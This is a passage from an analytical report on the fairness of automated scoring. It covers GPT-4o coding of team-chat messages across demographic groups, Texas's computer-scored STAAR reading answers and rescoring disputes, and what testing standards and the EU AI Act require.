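By this measure, GPT-4o was 7 points above the human baseline for White participants and 7 points below it for Black participants. The two measures can differ because kappa subtracts chance agreement and the regression allows for differences between teams. The rates for Black participants are uncertain by about 8 points either way, so they neither prove that GPT-4o fell short nor support the claim that it matched the human baseline.

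Replacing the expert with GPT-4o also reversed the difference between groups. The second human agreed with the expert more often on messages from Black participants than on those from White participants, but agreed with GPT-4o less often on messages from Black participants. The interaction was 0.330 with the expert and −0.471 with GPT-4o. Neither was significant (p = 0.29 and p = 0.12), but two non-significant results with opposite signs are poor evidence that the group differences are the same. Testing directly whether they differ would be more informative.

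The result for Asian participants, however, depends on which human coder GPT-4o is compared with. GPT-4o agreed with the second human on 68 per cent of Asian participants' messages, slightly more often than on those of White participants. The expert may have read some of these messages differently from both the second human and GPT-4o. Examining the disputed messages would resolve more of this question than running another regression.

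### Small samples and sixteen comparisons

Hao and colleagues also mention chance as a possible explanation, since some groups were small. Each person wrote about 15 messages per task on average, so the 253 messages from Black participants in Negotiation probably came from only about 16 people. A few people who write in an unusual way could produce the gap.

Low statistical power can hide a real difference, but it is not a reason to dismiss a significant one, because a correct test gives false positives 5 per cent of the time when no difference exists, whatever the sample size. Low power does exaggerate the differences that a study detects. The interaction has a standard error of 0.318, so only an estimate beyond 0.62 in either direction could be significant. If the true interaction were −0.3, a significant estimate in the right direction would have to be more than twice the true size.

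The number of comparisons is a better reason for doubt. The four regressions of GPT-4o's agreement with the expert contain 16 coefficients for gender, race or their interactions with tasks. If no group differences existed and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

The chance of at least one p-value of 0.018 or lower would be about one in four. These figures are rough because the tests overlap, but one p-value this low among 16 tests is not surprising.

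The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 16 tests the threshold is 0.003, and the interaction's p-value is well above it. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applied the same correction to 21 tests of whether a language model's disagreements with human annotators depended on the annotators' demographic group, and none of the results remained significant.

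But a strict correction guards against false discoveries, while a testing programme that wants to avoid harming a group is more concerned about missing real bias. At a significance threshold of 0.003, the interaction would have to reach about 0.94 to be detected, which is enough to lower an agreement rate from 71 per cent to 49. Hardly any realistic bias would be detectable in a sample of this size.

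Some of the 16 comparisons were more likely than others to show a problem. Of the three tasks, Negotiation had the lowest human agreement, so one could have predicted that problems would appear there first. Counting only the three interactions between race and Negotiation gives a threshold of 0.017. The result just misses it, which is a reason to collect more data. If the gap is as large as it looks, about 400 messages from Black participants in Negotiation, instead of 253, should give an 80 per cent chance of confirming it, though a smaller gap would require many more.

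### Equal agreement, unequal scores

Even if larger samples showed no gap, that would not establish fairness. Hao and colleagues call consistent coding only a necessary condition for it, because differences can appear when a programme combines the codes into scores. They want fairness to be discussed at the level of scores.

The simplest score is a count of messages in one category, such as "sharing information". Imagine two groups that each write 100 messages, of which 20 belong in that category according to human raters. The machine agrees with the humans on 90 of the 100 messages in each group:

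| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the category, human coding | 20 | 20 |
| Messages the machine missed | 5 | 10 |
| Messages the machine wrongly added | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Messages in the category, machine coding | 20 | 10 |

In group A, the errors cancel out. In group B, they all go in the same direction, and the group loses half its score. If M is the number of missed messages and F the number of wrongly added ones, then

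disagreements = F + M

error in the count = F − M

Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of coding error, while the score depends on their difference, so the error in the score cannot be determined from agreement unless agreement is perfect. The regression would show no group effect. Kappa would be 0.69 for group A and 0.62 for group B, but this gap of 0.07 is smaller than the width of the confidence intervals for the minority groups in Hao and colleagues' study.

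A programme can find this error by counting each message as 1 if it belongs to a category and 0 if it does not, then comparing the human and machine means. In group B, the human mean is 0.20 and the machine mean is 0.10. The standardized mean difference is about −0.28, nearly three times the ETS limit for subgroups. Anyone who uses codes for scoring should run this comparison for every category and every group, along with the checks of agreement.

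Errors in one direction do occur in practice. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that language models assigned most codes to interview passages too often, and that for many codes the errors were related to the speaker's characteristics. The models in that study are now old, but this pattern of errors would distort scores. Researchers who use automatic labels as data face the same problem. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of software that guesses people's demographic group from their names, argues that the error that matters is the one in the final estimate, which accuracy does not measure.

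*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) is more hopeful. In its simulations, even biased and fairly inaccurate classifiers were useful when researchers had suitable human-coded data and corrected for the errors, whereas merely reporting accuracy gave little protection. For a single category, a simple correction reverses the formula for the PISA answers:

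corrected share = (machine's share − w) / (1 − m − w)

As before, m is the rate of wrong rejections and w is the rate of wrong acceptances. For group B, m is 0.5 and w is 0, so the corrected share is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20, which matches the true share.

The correction works only with error rates from the group being scored. If a programme combined the human-coded messages from both groups, m would be 0.375 and w about 0.031. The corrected counts would then be 28 for group A and 12 for group B, although both should be 20, so the correction would widen the gap between the groups instead of closing it. Separate rates are suitable for estimating group averages in a survey, but using them for individual scores would give two people with identical machine codes different results because of their race.

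It is also slightly too strong to call consistent coding across groups necessary for fair scores. If only "sharing information" counts towards the score, GPT-4o can confuse greetings with reminders about the time more often in one group than in another without changing anyone's result. Random errors can also cancel out over a long test. Whether or not the coding is consistent, a programme should therefore check how it affects the scores before approving or rejecting the model.

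### How scoring rules change errors

Random errors cancel much less for one person than for a group. If someone from group A writes 20 messages, four of them in the scored category, then with that group's error rates the machine's count is right on average but typically off by about 1.3, a third of the true count. Scores are even less reliable for people whose conversations end early.

Some scoring rules turn equal error rates into unequal scores. Hao and colleagues mention that codes can indicate whether someone has shown a skill at all. Suppose the machine wrongly finds a skill in 5 per cent of messages, whoever wrote them. A person who never shows the skill but writes 10 messages has a 40 per cent chance of getting credit for it, and one who writes 40 messages has an 87 per cent chance. A group that writes more messages therefore gains an advantage, even though the error rate is the same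 for every group. Scoring the share of a person's messages that show the skill removes this advantage, but it lowers the scores of people who add a lot of friendly small talk.

Errors can also spread when a coding scheme has subcategories. Cui, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to apply such schemes. When the model chose a main category first and then a subcategory, a mistake in the first choice often led to a mistake in the second. Asking for the subcategory directly gave more stable results.

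Vantage, Google's test of teamwork and other skills, codes chat messages and turns the codes into scores. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A person spends 30 minutes on a joint task with teammates played by a language model. Another language model then rates each of the person's messages 20 times, either with a level from 1 to 4 or with "no evidence" of the skill. If any of the 20 ratings is "no evidence", the message gets that code. Otherwise it gets the most frequent level. A regression trained on human ratings converts these codes into a score for the whole conversation.

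Human experts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.45 to 0.64, and the model agreed with them about as well. In a separate study of 180 students' creative work, kappa was 0.66 for single items, but total scores correlated at 0.88 with those of human experts. One would expect this if many of the errors on single items are random.

However, the "no evidence" rule can only remove evidence, and one such rating out of 20 is enough to discard a message. Suppose a message does show the skill, but the model has a 1 per cent chance of choosing "no evidence" in each rating. If the ratings are independent, the system discards the message with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance per rating, the probability is 64 per cent. A small difference in how reliably the model recognises the skill in two ways of speaking can thus become a large difference in how much of each person's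 evidence is kept. The regression can correct for the average loss, but a single formula for everyone cannot correct for one group's additional loss.

Globerson and colleagues have not tested whether this happens. The 188 participants in their teamwork study were native English speakers aged 18 to 25 in the United States, and they leave other cultures and languages to future work.

Vantage addresses a problem that better coding cannot solve. People can show that they know how to settle a conflict only if a conflict arises. When a language model steered the teammates towards disagreement, 85 per cent of conversations contained enough evidence to rate conflict resolution, significantly more than without steering. In a team of four people, each person's opportunity to show this skill depends on the other three. If members of one group more often end up with agreeable teammates, they will have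 fewer messages that count, even with perfect coding.

### Perfect codes for different behaviour

Even a perfectly applied category may fit one group's way of talking better than another's. In the scheme that GPT-4o applied, "C B A?" and "So how about ABC if we all agree?" are examples of eliciting information, while "I think we should do it outside" is an example of sharing it, though all three are proposals. A score based on sharing would favour people who state their proposals over those who phrase them as questions out of politeness. The "acknowledging" category includes both "okay, thanks" and the offer of a compromise, so the number of such messages is a weak measure of how well someone negotiates.

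In *Toward Fair and Scalable Assessment of Socially Shared Regulation of Learning* (2027; presented at a conference in summer 2026), Jiang, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 code 5,830 messages that students wrote during a science task. The categories covered how a team manages its own learning, such as by planning the work or encouraging one another. The models' agreement with human coders was strong, approached the agreement between humans, and improved when the prompt included more context. It was also consistent across students from underserved schools and other schools.

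Teams from the underserved school context shared more information about the task, while the other teams did more planning and paid more attention to feelings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team from an underserved school writes 40 messages sharing information and 10 about planning, and a team from another school writes 30 and 20. With one point per message, both teams score 50. If the test designer counts planning double, the first team scores 60 and the second 70. If the designer counts information double instead, the first team scores 90 and the second 80.

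All three results come from the same error-free codes. The ranking depends on how the designer defines good teamwork. To defend double points for planning, the designer would need evidence that planning helps teams from both kinds of school solve the problem, and that the students had equal reason to plan. A team that already knows how to divide the work may have little need to discuss it.

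## Computer scoring of the Texas STAAR tests

Most systems for scoring team chat are still experiments, but a computer already scores most of the written answers in Texas's school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). More than 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, according to the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). A point or two can decide whether a pupil must take extra lessons or can graduate. The results also help determine the A-to-F grade given to every school and district, and the state can take over a district after years of failing grades.

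A new law required at least a quarter of STAAR questions to be open-ended from 2022–23, as Tamez-Robledo (2024) explains in *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* This greatly increased the number of written answers. In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began scoring these answers with an engine built by Cambium Assessment.

### How the engine learns and who reads the answers

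The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the scoring system for the state's reading language arts (RLA) tests. Each test that spring had two short-answer questions and an essay. When people score an essay, two raters each give it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling, and the pupil's score is the total from both raters. An essay with no points for ideas gets none for conventions either.

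The engine measures features of writing quality and meaning. For each of the two essay scales, one model predicts the first rater's score and another predicts the second's, and the engine combines the predictions into a total. Cambium first trained the models on answers to trial questions from earlier years. A few days after the spring tests ended, it retrained them on that spring's answers and rescored everything. State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI and does not "learn" from one answer to the next.

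The second round of training used between 2,515 and 23,129 answers per question, with the fewest for the essay in English II, a high-school test. The training answers came from the first pupils whose papers people had finished scoring, and two raters had agreed on most of them. The models were therefore trained on relatively few of the borderline answers on which human raters disagree.

The engine gives some answers an automatic zero, for instance if they are blank, mostly copied from the reading passage, or too short. It sends others to human raters for one of three reasons. About a tenth are chosen at random, as a check. Others are unusual, for example because they contain many words that are new to the engine. The third group consists of the answers for which a separate statistical model estimates that the engine's score is least likely to match a person's. The raters do not see the engine's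 score, and their score is used instead.

| What happened to the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Engine's score counted | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| Person scored it: random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Person scored it: unusual answer | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Person scored it: low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |

People scored 28 per cent of the 9.7 million answers, a little more than the quarter officials usually mention. Unlike GRE essays under ETS's check-score design, most answers in Texas are read by a person only if someone asks for a review.

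### Results for groups of pupils

Cambium took its limits for QWK and the standardized mean difference from the 2012 ETS framework. For short answers, it also required the computer's exact agreement with the final human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two human scorers.

Every question passed in the random sample. On short answers, the engine agreed with the human score 87 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because experts had settled disagreements in the human scores and the sample included answers used to train it. But pupils receive the engine's scores only where its confidence is higher, so those scores should be more accurate than these figures suggest.

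The agency also published results for seven groups. They include "emergent bilingual" pupils, the Texas term for English learners, who wrote nearly a quarter of the answers in the sample. The essay results, averaged over the eight tests, were:

| Pupils | QWK, ideas | Engine minus human, ideas | QWK, conventions | Engine minus human, conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.88 | +0.04 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
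| Boys | 0.89 | +0.03 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Black | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Latino | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| White | 0.87 | +0.02 | 0.82 | −0.03 |
| Low-income | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| English learners | 0.87 | +0.04 | 0.82 | +0.01 |

The differences, measured in standard deviations, are all small. Chance is unlikely to have had much effect on them, since even the smallest groups had more than 3,600 answers per question. For the answers it covers, this is the strongest evidence of subgroup consistency among the systems examined here.

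One short-answer question in English II failed the check for boys and English learners. The engine's exact agreement with the human score was 5.5 points below the human level for boys and 5.8 points below it for English learners. It was 4.6 points below for all pupils, so the engine was weak on this question in general, and those two groups fell just beyond the limit.

Cambium also applied the 0.15 limit for mean differences to groups, although the ETS framework limits group differences to 0.10. Under the 0.10 limit, 10 of the 224 group results would have failed. Seven came from a single third-grade reading question on which the engine scored every group too high. The other three were essay scores for conventions, which were too low for boys in grade 3 and for White pupils in grades 3 and 9. The engine did not score Black, Latino or low-income pupils or English learners too low in any of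 the ten.

The agency did not compare pupils from different groups whose answers had the same human score, so it did not test the conditional definition of fairness from the research on spoken English. Suppose English learners' essays average half a standard deviation below the overall mean when people score them, and the engine places each essay only 90 per cent as far from that mean as people do. The engine should then score the group 0.05 standard deviations higher than people do. If it scores them only 0.01 higher, an English learner gets 0.04 standard deviations less than another pupil for an equally good essay. A penalty of this size would be minor, but a larger one cannot be ruled out without the groups' average scores, which the agency's results do not include.

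There are also no results for Asian American pupils or for pupils with disabilities such as dyslexia. The results cover only tests in English, although Texas also has reading tests in Spanish for grades 3 to 5. Like all such comparisons, they depend on the human ratings being fair.

### Zeros that nobody checks

About 320,000 essays, a tenth of the total, got an automatic zero in spring 2024. In grade 3 the share was almost 16 per cent. Most of these essays either had eight words or fewer or had at least 80 per cent of their text matching the passage, the question or the instructions. The random check excluded essays with an automatic zero and covered 10 per cent of the rest, or 9 per cent of all essays.

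Many of these zeros are surely right, and human raters have similar rules for answers that are too short or contain no original writing. But the agency did not report how often a person would have disagreed, or which groups received the zeros. Pupils still learning English may write less and reuse more of the passage's wording. If 2 per cent of the automatic zeros were wrong, 6,400 pupils would have lost points, and none of the agreement figures would show it.

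In spring 2024, an answer of more than 30 characters that was mainly in Spanish got a zero without human review. This affected only about one answer in a thousand. Human raters also have a code for answers in the wrong language, so the rule did not originate with automated scoring. Tamez-Robledo instead mentions the possibility that the system would send such answers to a person, and quotes Rocio Raña, whose company makes tests for bilingual children, as saying that this separate treatment would be discriminatory. It is still unclear how well the software handles answers that mix the two languages.

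About 65,000 other answers went to expert raters because the answers contained too many unfamiliar words. The experts gave 97 to 100 per cent of them a zero, depending on the question, and the Texas Education Agency is considering whether to stop sending such answers to people. That would save time and barely reduce overall accuracy. But the few pupils who lost points would probably be those with the most unusual spelling, some of whom may be dyslexic or new to English.

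### The dispute over zero scores

School leaders began to complain soon after the engine was introduced. Some had seen a jump in zeros on the December 2023 tests. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told the television station NBC DFW that 45 to 50 per cent of pupils were scoring zeros, depending on the grade.

The state had two explanations. First, many of the pupils who took the December tests were repeating them, which would lower scores whether a person or a computer marked the answers. Second, the scoring rules had changed. Tamez-Robledo reports that earlier versions of STAAR gave a zero only to blank or nonsensical answers, while the new rules allow a zero for weak content.

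The random sample from spring 2024, in which people and the engine scored the same essays, supports the second explanation. In every grade, people gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did. The gap was widest in grade 5, where people gave a zero to 47 per cent of the essays and the engine to 38 per cent. If people had scored every essay that spring, they would therefore have given more zeros, at least among essays that had not already received an automatic zero.

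This does not establish what happened in December 2023, when the questions, the pupils and the trained models were different. It also does not show that the new rules are good. A rule that gives a zero to both a weak attempt and a blank page hides differences between pupils, whether a person or a computer applies it.

### What the rescoring figures can show

Districts can ask the state to have a person rescore an answer. Menchaca reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before. Computers had originally given 58 per cent of the raised scores and people 42 per cent.

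The 58 per cent may look like evidence against the engine, but its meaning depends on how many of the requests concerned computer-scored answers, a figure missing from the published totals. If each request concerned one score, the possibilities include:

| Computer-scored share of requests | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

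In the first row, the requests have the same mix of human-scored and engine-scored answers as all answers did in 2024, and human scores need correction almost twice as often as engine scores. This would not prove that people score worse, because the system sends them the hardest answers to score. In the last row, the engine looks worse. The state could resolve the matter by publishing the number of requests for each kind of scorer.

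Requests are also a biased sample, because teachers pick answers they think deserve more points and districts have no reason to question a score that is too high. The record can therefore reveal only scores that were too low, and it cannot show whether the engine scores too low or too high on average.

Even with a neutral scorer, many reviews would lead to a higher score. In the 2024 sample, two people gave the same essay different scores for ideas in 31 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the grade. If half of those second scores were higher, 16 to 20 per cent of essays would gain from another reading, even if teachers did not select which essays to send for review. Overall, 21 per cent of reviews in 2026 raised the score, and that rate alone is not evidence of anything beyond ordinary disagreement between readers.

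The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain this way. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, a post by the Texas teachers' association ATPE, reports preliminary figures showing that 70 per cent of the third-grade tests sent for review statewide, and 85 per cent of those in Dallas, received a higher score. Skilful selection by teachers could account for part of this, but rates so high suggest that something was pushing third-grade scores down. In 2024, the engine's scores for conventions were also furthest below human scores in grade 3, by 0.10 standard deviations, although the questions and models were different in 2025. Comparing engine and human scores on a random sample of third-grade essays from 2025 would show whether the engine was at fault.

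The state's figure for changed scores is also weak evidence that the scoring was accurate. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of written reading answers changed score in 2026. But if pupils wrote about as many answers as in 2024, districts requested reviews of fewer than 1 per cent of them, so the share of changes was almost certain to be low, however many of the unreviewed scores were wrong.

The increase in requests may have causes other than worse scoring. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes it to publicity from superintendents and the press. Another likely reason is that districts have been able to download written answers in bulk since spring 2026, a change the Texas Education Agency (2025) announced. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, sees a problem of trust, with teachers increasingly disagreeing with the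 scores on essays they have read.

### Who gets a correction

A review costs a district $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. At the overall success rate for 2026, a district would pay about $190 in fees for each score raised. Dallas does better because it chooses well which tests to submit. Menchaca reports that Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests and that 34 per cent received higher scores. Its fees would therefore have been about $170,000, or $97 per raised score. According to district officials, automatic and requested reviews together raised the state ratings of five Dallas schools.

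Districts need staff time as well as money for the fee, since someone first has to read the answers and compare them with the scoring rules. After the December 2025 tests, districts had two weeks for this, from 15 to 29 January, according to a bulletin from the Texas Education Agency (2026). A large district can assign staff to the job more easily than one with a single testing coordinator.

In 2026, more than 250 of the roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks in Texas asked for reviews, and nearly 90 per cent of those that asked had at least one score raised. Some of those that did not ask may have had little to gain. The North East district in San Antonio, for example, looked at its scores and decided that requests would not help its pupils' scores or its schools' ratings. The totals do not show whether poorer districts asked less often or whether English learners got their share of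 the corrections.

Unequal access to reviews can make scores unfair even if the engine scores all pupils the same way. In a hypothetical case, two districts have 1,000 essays each, and in each district the engine scores 100 essays a point too low and 100 a point too high, so the averages are right. One district requests 300 reviews and gets 60 of the low scores corrected, for $12,000 in fees. The other requests none. The first district's average rises by 0.06 points, and 60 of its pupils now have a point that equally good writers in the other district lack. The engine would still pass every subgroup check, because those checks compare scores before corrections.

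The state has reduced this inequality for some pupils. Since December 2025 it has rescored essays free of charge, without needing a request, if the pupil is within one point of the next performance level. This helps pupils whose districts would never have asked for a rescore. It also lets districts with enough staff concentrate on other cases. One district told the Tribune that it requested reviews for pupils who were two points short.

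In a separate review in 2026, experts rechecked answers of a word or phrase, which the engine does not score, and about 27,200 pupils gained credit, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), a reprint of another Tribune article. An official gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The state applied the changes everywhere and updated the ratings without requiring a request or an appeal, so a pupil's chance of a correction did not depend on the district's budget.

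Corrections can also come too late. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), they arrive weeks after the school year ends, and in the meantime some pupils believe they have failed and may have to take a remedial class. Arlington, another district near Dallas, submitted its requests in June. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, the state said in late July that a problem on its side would keep the new scores out of the school ratings, and the district planned to appeal.

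### The case for the engine

The state defends the engine mainly by citing cost and speed. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. In 2024, officials had said they needed 2,000 scorers, compared with 6,000 the year before.

Computer scoring saves roughly $5 or $6 for each pupil who takes a reading test. Schools could spend that money on teaching, and earlier results give them more time to arrange help before the next school year. Scoring by hand would not remove errors, since human scorers gave 42 per cent of the scores that the state raised in 2026.

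Texas could keep automated scoring and still have people read more of the answers. In 2024 about 7 million reading answers never reached a person. If the whole saving came from those answers, human scoring would cost $2 to $3 per answer. The actual cost is probably lower, because the engine scores other subjects too. Having people read another 100,000 answers would therefore cost at most $300,000, or about 2 per cent of the saving. That would pay for a random check of the automatic zeros and more automatic reviews in districts that make few requests.

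The argument about speed may soon weaken. Texas will replace STAAR with a new test, the Student Success Tool, in 2027–28, according to the Dallas Regional Chamber's *North Texas school districts continue trend upwards in latest PK-12 accountability ratings*. Under the schedule in the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), pupils will take the writing part of the year-end reading test in the first half of April and the rest in May, to leave enough time to score the written answers.

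## What professional standards and law require before use

The Texas Education Agency concluded from its 2024 results that its mix of computer and human scoring was "accurate, reliable, and fair". Its main evidence was that every question had met the criteria for agreement with human raters. The testing profession's standards require more than this, but they are not legally binding. Legislation is binding but covers only some tests.

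### The scoring provisions of the 2014 Standards

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is a list of numbered standards, many with a comment. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 sources for the testing company ACT and quotes the standards relevant to scoring.

Two of the standards concern documentation. Standard 6.8 says that when a computer scores complex answers, "the accuracy of the algorithm and processes should be documented". Standard 4.19 adds that developers should describe what answers at each score level are like, along with "the theoretical and empirical bases for the use of the algorithms". A high QWK can serve as an empirical basis. The theoretical basis explains why the things the machine measures belong to the construct, so a developer who can report only agreement has met only part of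 Standard 4.19.

Standards 4.18, 4.20 and 4.21 cover clear scoring criteria and the training and monitoring of human scorers, including drift in their scoring over time. They also matter for automated scoring, because most scoring models are trained on human ratings.

Under Standard 3.8, whoever develops or uses a test with constructed responses should "collect and report evidence of the validity of score interpretations for relevant subgroups". Agreement between automated and human scores within each group is only part of that evidence, because the standard concerns what the scores mean. According to the comment on the standard, programmes should also review scoring algorithms for possible sources of bias.

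The comment on Standard 2.7 states that "interrater agreement does not guarantee high reliability of examinee scores", since people do better on some tasks than on others. Suppose scores on any two essays by the same person correlate at 0.5. A one-essay test then has a reliability of 0.5, even if all raters and machines agree perfectly. Adding a second essay raises the reliability to 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

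Nobody enforces the *Standards* directly, and outsiders often cannot check whether a company follows them. AERA's *New Edition of Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing To Be Released*, the announcement of the 2014 edition, acknowledged a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. Other guidance is also voluntary, including the ETS thresholds, the ten standards that Wood and colleagues distilled from their sources, and ETS's principles in Johnson (2025), *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*.

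Professional recommendations can become binding when they are written into a contract. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, expect American states to negotiate the use of AI with their vendors through requests for proposals and change requests. A state that copies a threshold into a contract should first work out what it permits. One limit that Wood and colleagues list allows the standard deviation of machine scores to be as little as two thirds of that of human scores. Suppose a machine at this limit correlates with human scores at 0.8, and responses with the same human score get the same average machine score whichever group they come from. Each group's average would then be only 53 per cent (0.8 × 0.67) as far from the overall average under machine scoring as under human scoring. A group that human raters place 0.6 standard deviations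 above the overall average would lose 0.28 standard deviations, nearly three times the ETS limit for subgroups.

### The validity argument, from an answer to a decision

A validity argument is the chain of claims that connects a test taker's writing to the use of the result. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) stresses that each claim builds on the earlier ones. If a scoring system is biased against a group, the argument fails even when the evidence for the later claims is good.

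Suppose a machine marks which of ten ideas each pupil's explanation in a biology test contains, and a school uses the total to choose pupils for an advanced class. The school needs evidence for five claims:

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The question lets pupils from every group show what they know | Reviews and trials of the question with pupils from each group |
| Code | The machine finds the ideas that are there and no others | Missed and wrongly credited ideas, counted separately for each group |
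| Score | The total is a sound summary of the codes | Reliability across questions, and human and machine totals compared by group |
| Interpretation | A high total means a good understanding of biology | Relation to other measures of biology, in each group |
| Use | The class suits the pupils whom the score selects | Later results of pupils from each group, and errors near the pass mark |

Human–machine agreement mostly supports the second claim, and even there its value depends on the raters. Wood and colleagues quote an idea from Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski for making agreement more informative. A programme could tell some raters to read slowly and deliberately and others to read quickly. If the machine's scores are closer to those of the careful raters, it has probably learned more than how raters score when they read quickly.

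The last step needs its own check because the effect of a scoring error depends on the decision. The same error takes away a larger share of a group's places when places are scarce. If a machine scores a group 0.10 standard deviations too low, which is right at the ETS limit, and scores are normally distributed, a pass mark at the group's average reduces the number who pass by 8 per cent. The reduction is about 14 per cent if the pass mark is one standard deviation above the average, and 21 per cent if it is two standard deviations above.

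### Extra evidence for generative models

Unlike a regression on hand-made features, a general language model may score the same essay differently each time and has no list of features to review, so a testing body that uses one must provide more evidence to justify its use. In their advice to states, Lorié and Dadey say that operational scoring systems must be deterministic, validated against human ratings, and run in secure environments under local control.

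"Deterministic" means that the same answer always gets the same score. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, explain that the right settings usually make scoring deterministic, although differences in cloud hardware can still change the output. When this happens, they recommend giving the model the same prompt repeatedly and measuring how much the scores vary.

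This variation is worth measuring even if the settings can suppress it. Suppose a model gives an essay a 4 in 60 per cent of runs and a 3 in the others. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the score still depends on which seed was chosen. Averaging ten runs gives about 3.6, with a standard error of 0.15, which describes the model's scoring better.

Results must also hold when the prompt or the model changes. Sunkavalli's comparison showed that replacing a model with a newer version can shift the average score considerably. A testing body would quickly notice such a shift, but not one that affects only one small group, so it has to repeat the group checks for every new version. If the testing body runs the model on its own computers, it can keep the old version, for instance to rescore an essay on appeal.

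A language model can also write a justification for each score, but this text may sound convincing without showing what produced the score. Changing one thing in an answer and scoring it again is a better test, provided the programme uses the right statistic. Debelak and Ziegler trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify essays as high or low quality, using a public collection of 12,976 essays on eight topics. They then inserted ten random letters into each essay. In the test data, the classes before and after were almost perfectly associated (Yule's Q above 0.99), yet the share of essays rated high fell from 64 to 55 per cent. Nearly all the changes went in the same direction, which a measure of association barely reflects.

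A programme without human ratings could combine scores from several AI systems to cover more of the construct. But the systems may share errors, as language models did when marking undergraduate work.

### A 2026 proposal for essay scores

Debelak and Ziegler also propose three criteria for fairness. Machine scores should be accurate enough in every relevant group, about equally accurate across groups, and on average neither higher nor lower than human scores in any group. Programmes should also check combinations of groups, such as girls whose first language is Spanish, because a problem may affect only people who belong to both.

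The essay collection contained no demographic data, so the researchers used the eight essay topics in place of groups. They state that this illustrates the method and does not evaluate the fairness of a test. For the topic with the largest shift, the results table implies 148 test essays. Human raters placed 58 of these in the low class, and the model put half of those in the high class. It put only 11 essays in the low class that human raters had placed in the high class. If the topic had been a group of pupils, the model would have scored that group much too high.

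The researchers also trained a version that predicted a score between 0 and 1. Its average error was between −0.01 and 0.04 for every topic, so they concluded that it had no systematic bias. But an error of 0.04 exceeds the ETS subgroup limit whenever the standard deviation of the scores is below 0.4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and it gets close to 0.5 only if almost every essay scores near 0 or 1. With ordinary essay scores, at least one topic would almost certainly have exceeded the limit.

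The proposal therefore needs numerical minimums, because "accurate enough" is undefined until a programme sets one. The weakest topic in this version had a correlation of 0.65, below the usual 0.70. The three criteria also don't compare people whose essays are equally good. Debelak and Ziegler describe tests of separation and sufficiency but leave them out of the basic procedure because those tests rest on further assumptions. A machine could thus pass while giving different scores to equally good writers from two groups, as the speech scorer with one model per language did.

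### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide on admission in education and vocational training as high-risk. The law also applies to companies outside the EU if their system's output is used there, so it can apply to an American test that a Dutch university uses to select students.

The Act makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision. Its preamble gives the example of a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. E-rater once had a similar role on the GRE, but it went further because it determined which essays a second person read. A company that relies on the exception must document its reasons, and systems that profile people do not qualify.

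Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Their data must be sufficiently representative of the people the systems will be used to assess, and they must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also report accuracy, both overall and for specific groups, in the technical documentation.

Schools and testing bodies that use such a system must also monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and inform test takers. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it. Human oversight may be less effective than intended because people tend to trust machines too readily. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish, et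 al., 2024) lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the field's main challenges.

The Act sets no threshold for agreement and does not define accuracy for an essay score. In education, providers also assess their own systems, without an outside inspector. A provider that treats human ratings as correct could meet the duty to report accuracy by group with a table of kappas. The Act's data rules give regulators some means of questioning biased ratings, but it does not require the full validity argument.

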